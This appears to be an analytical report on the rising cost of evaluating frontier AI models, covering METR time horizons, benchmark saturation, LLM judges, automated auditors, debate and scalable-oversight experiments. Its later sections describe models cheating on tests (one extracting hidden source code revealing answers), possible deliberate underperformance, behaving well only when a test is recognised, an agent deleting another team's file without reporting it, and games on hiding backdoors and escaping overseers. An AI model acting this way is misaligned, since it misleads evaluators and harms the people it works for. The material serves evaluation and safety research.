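All 73 new tasks came from an existing METR collection and had passed its quality checks since the first paper. METR also removed 15 of the old tasks and changed 53, together about 40% of the original suite. The usual reasons were a confusing description, a scoring error or an easy way to cheat. Tasks therefore take labour to maintain after people have built and timed them.

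METR's older suite had 14 long tasks, and METR had timed people on 6 of them. The newer suite has 31 long tasks, but METR had human times for only 5 and used estimates for the other 26.

The extra tasks reduced the ratio between the top and bottom of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 11.5 to 4.3, but the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was wide again. The estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a ratio of more than 12. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes this to the small number of very long tasks, guesswork about how long they take humans, and a suite that was nearly saturated. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered her forecasts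 for software much too conservative.

In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The enlarged suite was then a little over three months old.

Before METR added much longer tasks in November, its evaluations of unreleased models relied on very few tasks. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. METR (2026) also concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify. The main evidence was one task, and a questionnaire and an interview in which Anthropic provided information.

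That task was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Such a task has advantages over a long list of pass-or-fail tasks: a computer measures the result, a better model can always get a better time, and earlier contestants have shown what people can do. But a single task covers only one kind of work, and its result doesn't convert into a time horizon.

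### What it costs to time people on longer tasks

The labour needed to time people on a set of tasks is

expert hours = number of tasks × (successes wanted ÷ success rate) × task length

if failed attempts take as long as successful ones. Suppose evaluators want three successful attempts at each task and half of all attempts succeed. They then need six attempts, so a 40-hour task takes 240 expert hours. The table prices this for 30 tasks at an assumed $100 an hour. The last column gives the time one person needs for a single attempt, working 40 hours a week.

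| Task length | Expert hours per task | Expert hours for 30 tasks | Cost | Duration of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 48 | 1,440 | $144,000 | 1 day |
| 40 hours | 240 | 7,200 | $720,000 | 1 week |
| 160 hours | 960 | 28,800 | $2.9 million | 4 weeks |
| 400 hours | 2,400 | 72,000 | $7.2 million | 10 weeks |
| 2,000 hours | 12,000 | 360,000 | $36 million | 50 weeks |

Thirty 40-hour tasks would thus take nearly three times the 2,529 hours that Kwa and colleagues needed for their whole suite. Labour grows in proportion to task length, an exponent of 1, because every other term in the formula stays the same. The exponent would be higher if people failed more often at longer tasks. For example, if the success rate fell from 50% to 25% while tasks became ten times as long, labour would rise twentyfold, an exponent of 1.3.

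With the enlarged suite, METR estimated that horizons doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. A doubling time of 3.6 months, which lies between these estimates, means horizons grow tenfold each year. At that rate, a set of tasks that costs $720,000 one year has to be replaced by one that costs $7.2 million the next. That is less than 1% of the cost of a $1 billion model, but close to METR's total spending in 2024.

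The people paid to attempt the tasks are fairly ordinary professionals. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Six attempts at each of thirty tasks makes 180, and the software industry employs far more than 180 suitable people. The supply is much smaller in a field such as research mathematics, where only a few dozen people may be able to attempt a given problem and most of them might fail.

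Time is a harder limit than money, because hiring more people lets evaluators run more attempts at once but doesn't make each attempt any shorter. Splitting a task among several people would help only partly, because METR excludes work that divides easily into independent pieces. It would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

If the best model's horizon grows tenfold a year, it doubles every 3.6 months, in which time a person working full time puts in about 620 hours. If a task twice as long as the current horizon takes more than 620 hours, the horizon will catch up with the task before the first person finishes it. Starting from 40 hours, the horizon would reach 620 hours in about 14 months. After that, evaluators would have to start timing people on tasks several doublings ahead of the horizon, or stop timing people.

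### How much do uncertain human times matter?

METR has already mostly stopped timing people on the longest tasks. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much errors in the human times change the result. Two autumn 2026 reanalyses of METR's data provide evidence on this.

Nguyen and Fithian report that about four people typically attempted each of the 228 tasks. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. Among the longest tasks, this was true of 26 out of 31. Across the whole suite, the time humans take still predicts well how difficult a task is for AI, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, except for a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking the relationship again whenever longer tasks are added to a test, because the pattern may not continue.

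METR's calculation treats the time humans take on each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler repeated the calculation with the uncertainty in those times included, and found that the confidence intervals for time horizons became only 14% wider. The choice of tasks and the randomness of the runs therefore contribute much more uncertainty than the human times do.

A systematic error is more serious, because adding tasks doesn't average it out. METR's task lengths leave out attempts by people who gave up or got the answer wrong. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for these attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times probably overstate how long the work takes an expert, because its contractors know less about the project than an employee would.

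Neither error is large compared with the pace of progress. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 47% error equals two months of improvement. Even the largest systematic error ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3, equals a little over four months. An evaluator who needs to know whether a model has passed some threshold could allow for an error of that size by acting about one doubling early.

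If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, its estimates of how long those tasks take would be too low for a typical professional. It would then underestimate both the time horizons of the newest models and the rate of progress. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this and asked METR for it.

Changing the tasks affected the trend more than any of the timing corrections did. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old task suite and 131 days with the enlarged one, a fall of about 21%. ErnestScribbler's variations changed it by less than 10%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Evaluators with a limited budget would therefore do better to build more long tasks and estimate most of the completion times than to time people carefully on a few tasks.

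Evaluators could check the estimates by timing experts on a few of the tasks. With six attempts each, five 40-hour tasks would take 1,200 expert hours, or $120,000, instead of $720,000 for all thirty. If estimates for single tasks are typically off by a factor of two, five timed tasks would reveal a systematic error larger than a factor of about 1.8. But the exponent would still be 1, because the timed tasks would have to get longer too.

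Evaluators could also stop measuring task difficulty in human time. Item response theory can place models and tasks on a common scale using only the models' successes and failures, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests in this way. However, a score on such a scale is harder to interpret than "a week of skilled work". And when every model fails a task, the results show that it is harder than the tasks they pass, but not by how much. Evaluators would need such tasks to put an upper limit on a new model's ability.

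### Questions and test material that wear out

Question-and-answer tests avoid the problem of long tasks, because an expert can write a hard question without working on it for weeks. But the questions soon stop being hard for new models. The best score on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, was 8% when Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That model used tools, so not all of the gain comes from the models' own knowledge. If scores followed a logistic curve through these two points, they would pass 90% about seven months later, and the exam would have lasted roughly two and a half years.

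The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), have released a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis found in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 already scored 68% on it. Removing bad questions makes scores more accurate, but it doesn't make the remaining questions much harder.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that tests become more expensive to create as models improve. Its example is GPQA, the science question set that includes GPQA-Diamond. GPQA cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024 but is much less than it costs to time people on long tasks. If such a set lasts two years and evaluators use it on 15 frontier models a year, the questions cost about $3,300 per model. Finding people to write the questions is the greater difficulty. A question is useful only if its writer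 knows the answer and the best models don't, and fewer people can write such questions with each generation of models.

Some tests also need material that evaluators have to buy. To test whether a model can exploit a flaw in real software without having read about it, they need flaws that nobody has published. If each costs $50,000 to $100,000, thirty would cost $1.5 million to $3 million, two to four times as much as timing people on thirty 40-hour tasks. The price doesn't depend directly on capability, but evaluators may have to pay it repeatedly. Once the software's maker publishes a fix, later models can learn about the flaw in training. Keeping the flaw secret to preserve the test would leave the software's users exposed.

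It takes less work to let the model search software in use today. If it finds a flaw and the attack works, it has demonstrated the ability, and nobody had to know about the flaw beforehand. If it finds nothing, the result is ambiguous, because the software may have no findable flaws.

### Tests whose answers check themselves

The best reply to the worry about experts is that checking an answer is a different job from finding it. If a computer can check the answer, evaluators don't need anyone as capable as the model, and the effort of checking depends little on how hard the answer was to find. The growth exponent of that effort can then be close to zero.

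Machine-checked proofs are the clearest case of evaluation that needs little expert work. A proof checker such as Lean checks each step of a formal proof and rejects any that doesn't follow. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), Andreas Maier describes OpenAI's AI-generated proof that multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 operations, which included a version of the exponent result in Lean. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so a panel that graded the answer against expert opinion might have marked it wrong. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but reading a statement takes far less work than finding its proof.

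Evaluators don't need to time experts on unsolved problems, because decades of failed attempts already show that the problems are hard. Some solutions are easier to check than others. In July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in algebra for three or more dimensions. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. By contrast, nine outside mathematicians verified an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, according to The Decoder.

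These unsolved problems are a poor way to measure capability, though. Nobody knows how hard one is until someone solves it, so a failure doesn't show how far a model is from success. Each problem can also be used only once, since the solution may be in the next model's training data. The famous ones can't measure gradual progress, because a model gets no credit unless it solves them.

Existing software gives a better scale. In MirrorCode, a test from Epoch AI and METR, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Evaluators can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. The original program serves as the specification, as Intel's own chips do for makers of Intel-compatible processors. METR reported in June 2026 that agents could complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks.

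Programs of every size already exist, from small utilities to operating systems, so evaluators can lengthen the tasks for years without writing new ones. Someone still has to choose suitable programs and inputs that exercise all their features. A program's length and age also give only a rough idea of how long a person would take to rebuild it, so the problem of estimated times remains. The computing needed still grows with the length of the task.

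Evaluators can ask forecasting questions without knowing the answers, because later events supply them. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but about a year before that the professionals had led by 20 points. Evaluators needed the professionals only for comparison, not to score the bots. New questions are always available, and no model can have seen their answers. But evaluators have to wait for the events, so the method suits questions about the next three months much better than questions about the next ten years.

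### Where self-checking stops

Automatically scored tests cover a biased sample of work. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest where software can recognise them, so models tend to improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warns that this may not extend to work that is harder to verify. METR's June report similarly describes agents that completed projects that would take experts days or weeks where progress was easy to check, but did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

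The gap between benchmark results and performance on real work may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with the horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference probably comes from converting one kind of score into another, and, as Naam discusses, some of the real tasks may have been impossible. But Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models weaker on tasks from its employees than on the more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

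This bias matters little to an evaluator who worries about cyberattacks, because a working attack is easy to verify. It matters much more when the decision depends on whether AI can run a research programme. A person may choose a research direction in an afternoon, but finding out whether the choice was right can take years, and more computing does not shorten the wait.

Safety is hard to check automatically because it concerns what a system doesn't do. A rebuilt program can match the original on every test input and still contain a backdoor for attackers, because the comparison covers only those inputs. A formal proof could rule out a backdoor if someone defined exactly what counts as one. Nobody has a comparable definition of harmful behaviour for a model that writes software, advises patients and negotiates with people.

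Evaluators then have to fall back on expert opinion. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* mentions one such case, in which researchers judged that Claude could not fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Asking experts takes little effort and can cover work that no benchmark includes, but their answer depends on how well they know the model and on whether their employer has an interest in the result.

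METR has begun to test judgement more directly. In one of its November tasks, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score them. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

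Evaluators also have to pay for expert scoring on every run, whereas they pay to time people only once per task and can reuse the result for every later model. Suppose a model attempts thirty 40-hour tasks six times each, and an expert needs four hours to judge each of the 180 results. Judging then takes 720 hours, or $72,000 at $100 an hour, for each new model. After ten models, evaluators would have spent as much on judging as on timing people on all thirty tasks. If judging takes a constant fraction of the task's length, its cost also grows in proportion to that length, an exponent of 1.

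## Can AI systems do the evaluating?

AI systems can do much of the evaluating, but people still have to check their work. They save the most labour in searching for bad behaviour, where people need to read only the transcripts a model has flagged. They save less in judging answers, because a judge no better than the model it judges can at most halve the number of answers people have to mark. They have so far saved METR's researchers little or no labour in designing tests.

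The case for automated evaluators is that they improve along with the models they test. Chip companies had a similar advantage, since each generation of processors sped up simulation of the next. If each new model could evaluate its successor, human effort could stay fixed and only computing would grow. But a processor can correctly simulate a design more complex than itself, while a model that judges another model's answer may need much of the knowledge that went into writing it.

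Human evaluation is hard to repeat as new models appear. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares models with experts on business decisions, argues that human evaluation is the best way to assess open-ended work. It also notes that extending such a test to newer models becomes steadily less feasible, because the organisers lose access to the original experts and a new group would give different scores.

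### Judging answers

A model judge can mark answers cheaply, often using a scoring guide. On PaperBench, which tests models on replicating research papers, a model grader checked about 400 criteria per paper for $66, less than the cost of an hour of an expert's time at $100 an hour.

Model judges also make systematic mistakes. They tend to favour their own answers, longer answers and answers that contain lists. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluators either treat the judge's scores as accurate or correct them roughly.

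Evaluators can correct a judge with a small sample of human marks:

1. The judge marks a large number of answers.
2. People mark a small random sample, which the judge marks too.
3. The evaluator adds the average difference between the human marks and the judge's marks in the sample to the judge's overall average.

Suppose an AI judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. In a sample of 200 of those answers, people pass 90% and the judge passes 81%. Adding the 9-point difference to the judge's 80% gives a corrected score of 89%. This method is right on average, but the correction is only as precise as a sample of 200 allows.

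Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many human marks such methods can save. If ρ is the correlation between the human marks and the judge's marks, a sample corrected in the best possible way is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many human marks without a judge. A correlation of 0.9 would make each human mark worth about five. But they proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's marks are right no more often than the model's answers are. The factor is then at most two, even if the judge marks an unlimited number of answers.

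For example, a model might answer 90% of questions correctly, and a judge might grade 90% of those answers correctly. Without the judge, the estimate of the model's score is uncertain because a random sample may contain too many or too few of the model's mistakes. With the judge and a full correction, the estimate is no more precise, because the sample may instead contain too many or too few of the judge's mistakes, which are just as common.

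The evaluator can still combine the two estimates. In the best case their errors are almost independent, and averaging them nearly halves the variance, as doubling the sample would.

The saving also depends on which mistakes the judge makes. In the table, the model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and every judge makes 100 mistakes. The last column shows how many answers humans must mark to estimate the model's score to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

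| Judge's mistakes | Value of each human mark | Human marks needed |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 1 | 860 |
| Passes all 100 wrong answers | 1 | 860 |
| Passes 50 wrong answers and fails 50 right ones | 1.25 | 690 |
| Fails 100 right answers | 1.8 | 480 |

The judge in the second row passes every answer, so it gives no information, yet it agrees with the human marks 90% of the time. High agreement is therefore poor evidence that a judge is useful.

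Dorner and colleagues found the same limit in practice. On the general knowledge exam MMLU and on a set of chatbot answers that experts had compared, the factor stayed below two, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The factor rose when the judge could give a probability instead of a pass or fail verdict, but still didn't reach two for the strongest models.

A weak judge can do even more damage to a ranking. If several models answer yes-or-no questions and all of them get right every question the judge gets right, they differ only on questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks correct answers to those questions as mistakes, so the best model ranks last unless the scores are corrected. A judge that grades 90% of answers correctly can misstate a model's score by up to 10 points in either direction, so only a gap of more than 20 points guarantees that two models are ranked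 in the right order. Frontier models often differ by a few points.

The proof assumes that the questions are sampled at random and that each answer is either right or wrong. Its most important assumption is that judging is about as hard as answering. If the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to twenty. Judges should therefore do best where checking is easy, as with code that a computer can run. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that run explicit checks before they give a verdict. These checks could make them much more accurate than judges that only read the answer.

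Where judging stays as hard as answering, a model judge reduces human effort once but doesn't slow its growth. If the expert time needed per answer grows tenfold a year, halving it offsets less than four months of growth. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction from an earlier model may not hold equally well for the next one, so evaluators can't simply reuse it.

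Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) point out in *JudgeBench* that more sophisticated answers require stronger judges. Better judging need not cost much. In one ranking experiment in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a frontier judge found all of the best candidates for about 42 cents. A cheap judge found half of them, and correcting its bias and choosing its comparisons carefully raised this to 82%. Expert marks are likely to remain the larger expense.

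### Searching for bad behaviour

An AI judge grades answers that someone has already collected. An automated auditor also creates the situations in which a model might behave badly. Anthropic released two such auditing tools in 2025, Petri and Bloom.

Petri starts from a researcher's short description of a situation. An auditor model plays the user, makes up the tools and documents the situation needs, and talks with the model under test. A judge model then scores the transcript. Bloom starts from a description of one behaviour, such as flattery. It writes many scenarios that might prompt the behaviour, runs them and estimates how often the behaviour appears.

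By a rough calculation, using an AI judge could cut the time people spend reading transcripts from 1,500 hours to 15. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean runs. If a person needed half an hour to read each transcript, reading them all would cost $150,000 at $100 an hour. Runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $1.84 on average. If an audited conversation costs three times as much, because three models take part, 3,000 of them would cost about $17,000. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts, people would read about 30 of them.

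Human effort thus falls a hundredfold in this example, far more than in judging answers, because the evaluator isn't trying to estimate a score. People only have to confirm or reject what the judge has flagged, and one confirmed case is enough to show that the model can behave badly.

The weak point is what the judge doesn't flag. If the judge recognises a share *d* of the real failures, *n* conversations without a confirmed failure rule out only failure rates above

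3 / (*n* × *d*)

If the judge detects 60% of failures, 3,000 clean conversations rule out failure rates above 1 in 600 instead of 1 in 1,000. Evaluators can make up for this by running 5,000 conversations. But more conversations don't help if the judge never detects a certain kind of failure, or if a failure occurs only in situations that neither the researcher nor the auditor model proposes.

The automated review that caught GPT-5 cheating also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. That conclusion depends heavily on *d*, because it rests on what the reviewing model did not find. In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR set a goal of finding scaling laws for automated monitors, which would show how the monitors' effectiveness changes as models improve.

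Ruling out rarer failures takes more human effort, because evaluators have to test more conversations, and ten times as many conversations produce ten times as many false alarms for people to read. A better judge can offset this. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless transcripts instead of 1%, evaluators could test ten times as many conversations with the same amount of reading. But someone still has to confirm that the judge's *d* is high enough, and subtler misbehaviour may lower it.

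### Designing tests

Petri and Bloom write scenarios, but a person decides what to look for and what counts as a failure. Designing a whole evaluation includes those decisions, and it is the job people most need help with because new models quickly saturate old tests.

In METR's November task, models designed evaluations for Kinniment and colleagues, but none of the evaluations was useful to METR's staff, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that none was good enough for METR to use.

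This seems to conflict with METR's rating of Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on the same task. The two results are compatible if the bar was a reasonable design, not one METR would adopt. If so, the best model can write a plausible proposal but can't yet save the researchers any work.

AI-designed evaluations can save labour even if most are unusable, because people can throw the bad ones away. If reviewing a design takes *r* hours and a share *u* of designs is usable, each usable evaluation takes an average of *r*/*u* hours of review. If review takes two hours and writing an evaluation by hand takes a hundred, AI designs save labour when more than 2% are usable.

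Finding no useful designs in a small test doesn't show that the share of useful designs is below 2%. If METR had scored 20 designs and found none useful, for example, the true share could still have been as high as 14%. The rise from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier suggests the share may soon be high enough, though Faisal notes that METR has few tasks of this kind.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers can recognise a bad design in two hours. Some faults, such as an easy way to cheat, appear only when an evaluation is in use. Easy ways to cheat were one reason METR had to change so many of its existing tasks. If reviewers had to run each design on several models before trusting it, reviewing a design could take almost as long as writing one by hand.

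### Can a weak judge decide between strong debaters?

All three jobs become harder once a model does work that its evaluators can't follow. One proposal for judging such work is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, who may be a person, decides between them. Its proponents hope that pointing out a flaw in an argument is easier than finding the answer without help.

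Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, but their theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real model has. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed that assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Their debates are "doubly efficient" because the model arguing for the correct answer does not need much more computing power than solving the problem would take, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the solution is.

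A simplified version shows how this can work:

1. The first model gives its answer and a record of every step that led to it. Some steps are mechanical, and others depend on a human judgement, such as whether a sentence in a contract is fair.
2. The second model looks for a wrong step and points to it.
3. The judge checks that step and ignores the rest.

The second model can't point to a step that fails if the record is correct. If the answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and a capable second model can find it. The judge checks one step, whether the record has a hundred steps or a million.

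If a contract requires 10,000 human judgements of six minutes each, making them all would take 1,000 hours. A debate that needed only ten such judgements would take one hour of human time, even for a contract ten times as long. The growth exponent for human effort would be zero, while the amount of computing would grow with the length of the work. This is the strongest theoretical result in favour of keeping human effort fixed.

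The theorem assumes that the problem breaks down into steps that a person or a computer can check one at a time. It also assumes that one debater argues for the correct answer and can do the work itself. Human judgements may be somewhat random, but small shifts in them must not change the final answer. The main theorem for this random case has a machine-checked version in Lean. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for a real model.

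A dishonest debater may also be able to make an argument whose flaw is very hard to find, which *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes as the "obfuscated arguments problem". The honest opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to point to the bad step. *How to Avoid Debate* studies an alternative in which a single model has to convince the verifier. This removes the need for two models that really oppose each other, but the problem must still have a form that allows efficient checking.

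Some evidence suggests that people can use help from a model they can't fully trust. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without it. They had ordinary conversations with a model much weaker than today's, and it wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

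Replacing the human judge with a model is harder to justify, because models did poorly on philosophical arguments in METR's November tests. If that weakness extends to debates, a model judge would be least reliable on questions whose answers nobody can check another way.

### How oversight changes with the gap

Theory can show that a weak overseer could succeed, but measuring how often it does requires experiments. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping its control.

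They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's score is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

The overseer has a 50% chance of winning when the two scores are equal and a 9% chance when the opponent's score is 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues gave each model one score for playing the overseer, another for playing the opponent, and a third for general ability, so they could measure how much general ability helps each side.

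They then calculated how well oversight would work if the opponent's general score were 400 points higher than the overseer's. They allowed the overseer to work in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. More stages make each gap smaller, but every stage has to succeed. If each of three stages succeeds 80% of the time, for example, all three succeed only 51% of the time. The table gives the results for the best number of stages.

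| Game | The overseer's job | Success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Success falls further when the gap widens. Even the best result is far from the standards of other industries, such as the US limit for aircraft of one fatality in 100,000 hours, which Engels and colleagues cite. The debate result is also less impressive than it looks, because a judge choosing between two debaters by coin toss would be right half the time.

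But the gap need not widen if the overseer improves too. The result then depends on which side benefits more from general ability. In Debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. Suppose a judge gains half a point of debating skill for every point of general ability and the debaters gain nothing. If the two sides start evenly matched and both improve by 100 general points, the judge's chance of success rises from 50% to 57%. Overseers also gained more than their opponents in Mafia and Wargames.

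In Backdoor Code, by contrast, the opponent's score rose steeply with general ability, while the overseer's hardly rose. A new generation of models would therefore make oversight harder even if the overseer came from the same generation. Stronger opponents scored higher because they more often produced a fault that worked, not because they hid it better. Overseers caught working faults about as often whether the opponent was strong or weak. The stronger opponents' advantage should shrink once nearly every attempt works, so extending the trend to much stronger models may overstate how hard oversight will become.

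These are games between models from 2025 or earlier, and some are only loosely related to evaluation. Pretending to escape in a story is very different from escaping, and the hidden faults were often obvious to people. Their most useful result is that greater ability helps the overseer more than the opponent in some tasks but not in others. Evaluators can choose forms of oversight where it does, and should expect to spend extra human effort where it doesn't.

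### Who evaluates the evaluator?

If one model judges another and a third model checks the judge, all three may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that the judgment is correct.

Some research on model judges already relies on models for its own scoring. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored only 15 of the 54 pieces of code in the test set. A model adjusted to match those experts labelled the other 39, so the study mostly measured how well a judge agreed with another model. Every judge and agent also came from the same model family. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), no person checked any of the scoring decisions, but each claim that relied on the small model used for matching was also supported by a test that didn't use that model.

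People can check an AI evaluator by marking a sample of the work themselves, but only where they can tell good work from bad. In other cases, the best approach is to test the evaluator on planted faults. Someone puts a known fault into a program or gives an agent a secret task, then counts how often the evaluator notices. Whoever planted the fault knows where it is, so the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Engineers test their own test suites in much the same way, by inserting bugs.

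METR used this approach when it gave agents a second task to pursue alongside one of its usual software tasks. Another model, acting as a monitor, reviewed their actions and flagged any agent that seemed to be doing something besides the software task. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. Evaluators can use such results to decide how strong a monitor they need and how often to retest it.

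Planted faults also provide the missing number in the calculation for automated auditors. If a judge finds 90 of 100 planted faults, its true detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, it would have to find all of about 300 planted faults. As with other samples, the number of planted faults needed doesn't grow with the model's capability.

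People don't have to plant every fault themselves. In Backdoor Code, the opponent hid a fault in a program and had to supply an input that made it produce a wrong result. A computer could then confirm the fault was real without a person reading the program. Models could produce thousands of such faults, and each new model could produce harder ones for the next evaluator.

It is difficult to make planted faults resemble real ones. Real sabotage may be spread over several files, whereas each fault in Backdoor Code sat in one short program. A model might also hide a fault less carefully when a researcher tells it to plant one than when it has its own reason to. The detection rate for planted faults would then overstate the rate for real sabotage, which matters most, and planting more faults of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

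## What does it cost when the model recognises or games the test?

Gaming adds modest routine work to most evaluations and occasionally a very large expense. Reviewing suspicious runs probably costs less than $100,000 per model, but a short inquiry into one serious incident in July 2026 used about $400,000 of computing. More spending can't fully solve the problem, because extra runs don't show what a cheating model could have done without cheating, or how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Cheating rates don't consistently rise with capability, but cheating may become harder to detect as models improve.

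A chip does not adapt to its tests, so engineers only have to choose good inputs and check the outputs. A capable model may recognise that it is being tested, score well without doing the task, or behave differently than it would in real use. Evaluators therefore have to check both the result and how the model got it.

In a capability test, cheating inflates the score and deliberate underperformance lowers it. In a behaviour test, a model that recognises the test may behave well for that reason alone, so a pass is weak evidence that it would behave well in real use. A failure is usually more informative, although a model might also misbehave because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

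### A score that cheating made unusable

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not get a reliable figure. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. It defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

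The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, which equals more than 16 months of progress if time horizons double every 3.6 months. The largest error in human task times that ErnestScribbler considered equals about four months of progress.

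Suppose a model attempts a task six times, with one honest success, one honest failure and four cheating runs. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 83% if it counts as success, and 50% if evaluators discard the cheating runs. The first two figures differ by the share of runs in which the model cheated, so running six hundred attempts would not narrow the gap if the model kept cheating at the same rate.

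Discarding runs with cheating removes the most data where the model cheats most. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this left METR with no results on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

METR could still conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities. This evidence was enough because METR did not think the model was close to that threshold. For a model closer to it, METR would probably have had to fix the tasks and rerun them, or accept a conclusion that relied heavily on the developer's own figures.

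### Do more capable models cheat more?

The evidence so far does not show that cheating rises steadily with capability. AISI looked for cheating in its capture-the-flag cybersecurity tasks, which allow models to break into systems only within set limits. It tested five models, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). All of them tried to cheat some of the time, and the rate showed no clear trend with capability, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. AISI thinks how a developer trains a model matters a great deal.

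The security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in December 2026. The company gave agents ordinary tasks that they could complete by cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. One agent, which had to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

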